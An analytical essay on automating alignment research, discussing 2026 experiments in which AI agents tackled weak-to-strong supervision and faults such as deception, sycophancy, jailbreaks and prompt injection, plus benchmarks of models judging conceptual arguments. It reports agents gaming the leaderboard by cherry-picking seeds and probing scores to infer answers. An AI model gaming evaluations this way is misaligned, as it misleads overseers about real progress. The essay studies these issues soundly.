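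The laboratory has to pay for 200 experiments to get this result, so a good steerer could still save it money by improving the ideas before anyone tests them. But agents may take over that job too, as Kees and janus feared. Laboratories now get a record of a person's choice whenever a researcher corrects an agent, and the outcome of many sessions, such as a training run that finally works, shows which steps were mistakes. Anthropic used this kind of hindsight in its test of next steps to compare models with people.

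An essay on what it means for a system to accept correction rarely has such an ending. If nobody's judgement of finished arguments correlates above 0.2 with their true quality, picking the apparent best of 200 gains at most 0.55 standard deviations. Steering a single argument at the same correlation gains 0.74 and requires much less reading. Bulk generation therefore doesn't make the person steering redundant in conceptual research, but her advantage is small. An automatic judge with a correlation of 0.27 could match her by sorting all 200 arguments, and it could do the same for every other question in the field.

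Loom is also cheap, because someone who reads a few dozen continuations a day needs almost no compute. By comparison, the Alignment Project's 60 or so grants average about £450,000, which would cover one median OpenAI researcher's use of agents for roughly four years and leave nothing for salaries. Human-steered generation may be one of the few ways for a conceptual researcher outside the large companies to use language models without depending on a laboratory's budget.

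The companies that do most of the capabilities research get the best models first. Alignment researchers get them early only if they work there or have special access, and the rest work with weaker models. The Indian Express reports that unreleased internal models are behind the acceleration at Anthropic. This undermines the plan in *Cyborgism*, which relied on keeping the best tools among alignment researchers to favour alignment over capabilities.

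The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that safety received about 6 per cent of Anthropic's computing power for AI research in a sample week in July 2026. The share was 12 per cent for research that AI carried out itself. Anthropic calls these figures conservative because it counted work as capability work if it helped safety and capability equally.

The difference between 6 and 12 per cent bears on premise 2 because it could mean that safety researchers at Anthropic rely more on agents' labour, and less on large experiments, than their colleagues do. If so, cheap AI labour would help them somewhat more than safety research's overall share of compute suggests. However, the figures cover one week at one company, and the labour includes coding as well as ideas.

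Nobody has measured which field the automation speeds up more. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that existing data may not capture this and proposes other measures, such as the share of research spending that goes to capital instead of people. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its compute between capabilities and safety, but according to the website Globaia, Anthropic dropped that check before METR reached any conclusions.

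## What do automated alignment researchers show about the need for ideas?

In 2026, Anthropic published two experiments in which AI agents did alignment research from start to finish, including coming up with ideas to try. Every problem came with a score, so the agents could test each idea immediately. If premise 2 is right that this kind of research is short of ideas, the agents should have done much better when people gave them good ones.

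### A weak teacher and a strong student

The April experiment simulated a problem that alignment researchers expect to face later, when people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A weak model takes the place of the human supervisors. It labels examples, often wrongly, and a stronger model learns from the labels. The score is 0 if the strong model does no better than the weak model, and 1 if it does as well as it would have with correct labels.

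In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues set a human baseline on the task of predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the task in parallel and shared their findings on a forum. After five days, or 800 agent-hours, they reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000.

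Some of the agents' methods were simple. One trains the strong model first on the half of the examples the teacher is most confident about, then on all of them at a lower learning rate. It scored 0.68, about three times the human result. A person could easily have thought of this method, so the agents' main advantage may have been that they could try far more ideas than two people can in a week.

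The scores on the original task are probably too high, because the agents could submit answers as often as they liked. Some tried many random seeds and kept the highest-scoring one, while others changed one prediction at a time and watched the score to work out the correct answers. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) says the team disqualified the hacks it detected and also tested methods on tasks the agents hadn't worked on. On those tasks, the best method scored 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. The runner-up scored 0.75 in mathematics but made coding worse. When the team tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

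### Ten failures and thirty human ideas

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, by Chen Yueh-Han, Jiaxin Wen and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, describes the August experiment, which covered ten common faults in language models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs) and jailbreaks (disguised requests that get a model to help with something harmful). Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault, with a shared literature survey and leaderboard. Each agent wrote up a method, used it to train a small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, received a score and repeated the process for up to 48 hours.

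For each of three to five public benchmarks, the researchers calculated how far the method moved the model from its untrained result towards a perfect one, as a fraction of that gap. The score was the geometric mean of these fractions, so a method scored zero if there was even one benchmark it didn't improve. The researchers also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

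The researchers kept another benchmark hidden from the agents to check that they had done more than learn the tests. For each of the ten faults, the model trained with the top method beat the untrained model on this hidden benchmark. The gains also held on models up to 4.7 times larger and in nearly all of the automated audits, which tested a model in simulated conversations.

In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. After 60 hours it had closed 65 per cent of the safety gap, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. But Sonnet 5 had been optimising the same kind of audit score used to measure the gap, so the result may overstate how well its method works.

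For comparison, 28 researchers submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten faults. They had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the faults. They could spend up to eight hours on an idea and use AI assistants to find papers, but the concept had to be their own. The team then implemented the ideas. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to surpass it.

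Each agent also cost only about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. If all five agents ran for those 6.4 hours, they cost about $130 in total, plus the processor time for training, compared with up to $1,200 for one human idea.

However, the researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any scores, while the agents saw roughly 150 scores for each fault. Chen, Wen and Kirchner therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison. With that many scores, the agents could win easily even if their ideas were no better on average than the researchers'. If the quality of ideas follows a bell curve and scores have a correlation of 0.9 with true quality, the best-scoring of 150 ideas would be about 2.4 standard deviations better than a typical one. The best-scoring of four, roughly the number of human ideas per fault, would be only about 0.9 standard deviations better.

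Whoever tries more methods is also more likely to get a high score by chance. If random variation in the scores had a standard deviation of 3 points (an invented figure), the best-scoring of 150 equally good methods would look about 8 points better than it was. The hidden benchmark partly guards against this, but the comparison with human ideas used the benchmarks the agents had been optimising for.

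The results for deception show how much the choice of comparison matters. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and the human ideas 20 per cent. But the human figure is an average over all the proposals, while the agents' figure is an average of the best methods from several runs. Anthropic also says that the agents' best method performed 20 per cent better than the best human proposal. The best human idea therefore closed between 62 and 71 per cent of the gap, depending on how one reads "20 per cent better".

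That idea was also largely the same as the agents' best method. Both train the model to answer under pressure as it would without pressure, using its own honest answers as examples. The human version concentrates on prompts where the model had given in to pressure. The agents' version adds pairs of prompts that differ only in whether a statement in them is true, so that the model learns to correct false statements and accept true ones. The human author had offered the training settings as starting values but had no chance to tune them. In this case the agents seem to have won by refining an idea that a person also had.

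### Did it matter where the agents started?

In 30 runs, Chen, Wen and Kirchner also gave the agents one of the human ideas as a starting point. They told the agents to implement it faithfully and then improve it or, after a fair try, replace it. These runs ended with about the same scores as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction.

On jailbreaks, the researchers also tried giving each of the five agents a different human idea. Over seven runs of each kind, the teams given no human ideas finished highest, though the differences were within the margin of error. The five ideas made the search more varied at first, but this advantage disappeared within about 20 methods. The initial variety was equivalent to an even split among 3.7 of the eight known families of method, compared with 2.8 when all five agents shared one idea. By the second half of the run, all the teams were down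 to the equivalent of 1.3 families.

The April experiment seems to support the opposite conclusion. Each agent began with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as using tools to inspect the model's internals or changing the weight given to different examples. Without these suggestions, the agents quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress.

| What the agents started with | Compared with | Result |
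|---|---|---|
| April: vague directions, different for each agent | No directions | Faster progress and a higher final score |
| April: specific ideas that Claude wrote in advance | Vague directions | Much worse |
| August: one human idea | The agents' own choice | About the same |
| August: five different human ideas, on jailbreaks | The agents' own choice | No better |

These results can be reconciled. A vague direction keeps the agents working on different approaches but lets them change course after an early failure, while a finished idea commits them to details that may not work. Wen, Qiu and colleagues found that many of the ideas Claude had written in advance sounded principled but were ineffective in practice. The August agents also used a newer model and started with a survey of the literature, which may have made suggestions less necessary. The evidence that vague directions help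 comes from comparing one team of nine agents that had them with one team that didn't, so the benefit could partly be luck.

The starting directions helped the April agents a good deal. But even without them, the agents scored almost three times as high as the human baseline, so the ability to run many trials seems to have helped at least as much.

These results don't show that the agents could do without human ideas, because the agents took many from published papers. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods used one published technique, training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. On power seeking, 95 per cent used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer over another. The runs with and without a human idea used the same kind of literature survey, so comparing them tests only whether a person needs to choose the direction. Without the survey, the agents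 in a sycophancy run closed 21 per cent of the gap instead of 29 per cent, but that difference is smaller than the usual variation between runs.

A different restriction shows more clearly that ideas matter. In one run on sycophancy, the agents could build any training data but had to use ordinary supervised training, in which a model imitates examples. They closed at most 4.5 per cent of the gap. When they could also use a technique that keeps the model's predictions close to those of a frozen copy of itself, they closed 18.7 per cent, and with no restrictions they closed 26.4 per cent. The agents tried the most methods in the most restricted run, so hundreds of trials couldn't make up for a missing idea, although that idea was already in the literature. Each condition was again run only once, but the differences are large.

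Variety for its own sake helped less. Across the ten faults, the variety of methods stayed roughly flat or declined slightly while the scores kept rising. The agents reached about 80 per cent of their final score in the first quarter of a run, when the search was still fairly varied. This doesn't show that the early variety was responsible, because random sampling with no learning would produce the same pattern. The best of 38 random draws from a bell curve is, on average, 81 per cent as far above the mean as the best of 150, which is about four times as many draws.

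The researchers then pushed two teams to be more original by letting them train only methods that a language model judged surprising. On sycophancy, the best method scored higher than without the filter but did worse in the audit, where it was barely better than the untrained model. On power seeking, the best method scored about the same as without the filter but was much safer in the audit, so originality can help even when it doesn't raise the main score. The same kind of automatic judge rated the human ideas on these two faults no more novel than the agents' usual methods.

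### When trials replace judgement

When an alignment problem has a good metric and trials take few resources, research on it works much like capabilities research. Agents take ordinary ideas from the literature, test many of them and refine whatever works. Steering by hand would add little here too, and Wen, Qiu and colleagues say they already have far too few people to pursue all their exciting research directions. Anthropic suggests that the volume of ideas might compensate for a lack of research taste, and that evaluation could replace idea generation as the main bottleneck in alignment research.

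The August experiment shows why evaluation is difficult even here. The researchers scored one team of agents on a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in the material it is processing. The team's best method closed 71 per cent of the gap on that benchmark. On two benchmarks the team hadn't seen, the method closed 2 per cent of the gap on one and widened the gap by 12 per cent on the other. Three teams working on jailbreaks, each scored on a different single benchmark, had the same result. The agents needed someone to choose several tests that together covered the fault.

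Better scores may not mean much beyond a certain point either. For deception and prompt injection, the researchers audited four methods each, from different places on the leaderboard. For prompt injection, the best method improved the audit result by 6.6 points and a middling one improved it by 6.2. For deception, the middling method did about as well as the winner. Four methods per fault is weak evidence, but much of the agents' later progress may have made little difference to how safely the models behaved.

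The short trials also matter. If each one took two days instead of about 30 minutes, five agents could test only five ideas in 48 hours. On the earlier assumptions, the best of five would be about 1.0 standard deviation better than a typical idea, compared with 2.4 for the best of 150, so knowing which ideas to test first would be much more valuable. Chen, Wen and Kirchner expect this for harder faults that appear only when a model has worked on a task for days, and they worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get. Long trials would also need more compute.

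Conceptual alignment research usually has no score, so an agent can't try 150 definitions and keep the one that works best. In April, people had already done the conceptual work before the agents started. They had thought of using a weak model to represent human supervisors and of measuring how much of the gap the strong model closes. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to invent problems and measures of this kind only at a later stage of automation. A score of 0.97 also doesn't measure whether a weak model is a good enough substitute for a person, which is a conceptual question.

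Progress on scored problems could indirectly help with conceptual ones. If the agents found a way to learn from weak supervision that worked in every field, Anthropic could use it to train better agents for tasks that people can't judge reliably. But the mixed results on coding and Sonnet 4 suggest that the methods found so far don't generalise that well.

### Can models judge conceptual arguments?

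A few researchers have begun to test models directly on conceptual questions. Nobody can mark answers to these questions as right or wrong, so *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can judge arguments about them. The dataset contains short texts that each defend a position and objections to each text, along with experts' ratings of the objections for qualities such as correctness and strength.

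One text gives a supposed derivation of a moral conclusion from purely factual premises: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all her beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One objection is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts gave this objection an overall rating of almost zero, because that premise is only about what someone believes. A much better objection is that the moral claim is hidden in the second premise, which implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia believes they ought to do. Claude Opus 4 rated the first objection 0.9 out of 1 for strength and gave it full marks for correctness.

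Models have improved since then. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines three tests into a score from 0 to 100. The first uses an enlarged version of the dataset, with 1,461 objections to 560 texts on subjects including philosophy and AI risk, and counts for 60 per cent of the score. The other two count for 20 per cent each. One tests whether a model's stated beliefs are logically consistent, and the other is a multiple-choice test of decision theory. In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6, against an estimated ceiling of about 91. Scores had risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024.

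The index hides large differences between the tests. The best model answers 98 per cent of the decision theory questions correctly, but those questions have correct answers. Epoch AI explains that the score on the test of objections is the correlation between the model's overall ratings and the experts', multiplied by 100. Because the experts disagree with each other, the highest achievable score is about 85. Even with perfect scores on the other two tests, Opus 5 would need about 56 on this one to reach its overall score of 73.6, so its ratings must correlate with the experts' at about 0.56 or more.

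In the earlier example, an automatic judge whose scores had a correlation of only 0.27 with true quality could match a person steering by hand in conceptual work, by sorting 200 finished arguments. This test instead measures correlation with expert opinion, and one researcher rated nearly all the objections. If experts' ratings correlated with true quality at 0.2, and the model detected quality only by agreeing with the experts, its own correlation with true quality would be about 0.11. Experts may be much better than that at judging a single objection to a short text, which is easier than judging a whole research proposal, but the test doesn't measure how often they are right.

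A model could also score well partly by recognising who wrote an objection. In the 2025 version of the dataset, objections written by models were disproportionately weak, and long ones written by the researchers were almost always strong. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports that training a model further on the ratings brought its judgements closer to the experts', mostly because it became better at spotting weak objections, many of them written by models. The improvement persisted when the researchers reworded the objections, so style alone doesn't explain it. But a judge that mainly rejects poor work is of limited use for choosing the best of several plausible ideas.

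If such judges became good enough at scoring conceptual arguments, agents could try hundreds of arguments, as they now try training methods. But mistakes that the judges shared with the experts would be hard to notice, because expert ratings have no independent check like the hidden benchmark and audits in the August experiment.

The index doesn't yet measure the ability to produce good conceptual arguments, which is the ability that matters most to the four-step argument. Cooper and colleagues have a way to measure it and hope to include it later. One model writes a new objection, and another rates it after seeing how experts rated existing objections. The weak model-written objections in the 2025 dataset are a poor substitute for this measure, because the researchers deliberately picked some that automatic judges had disagreed about or overrated.
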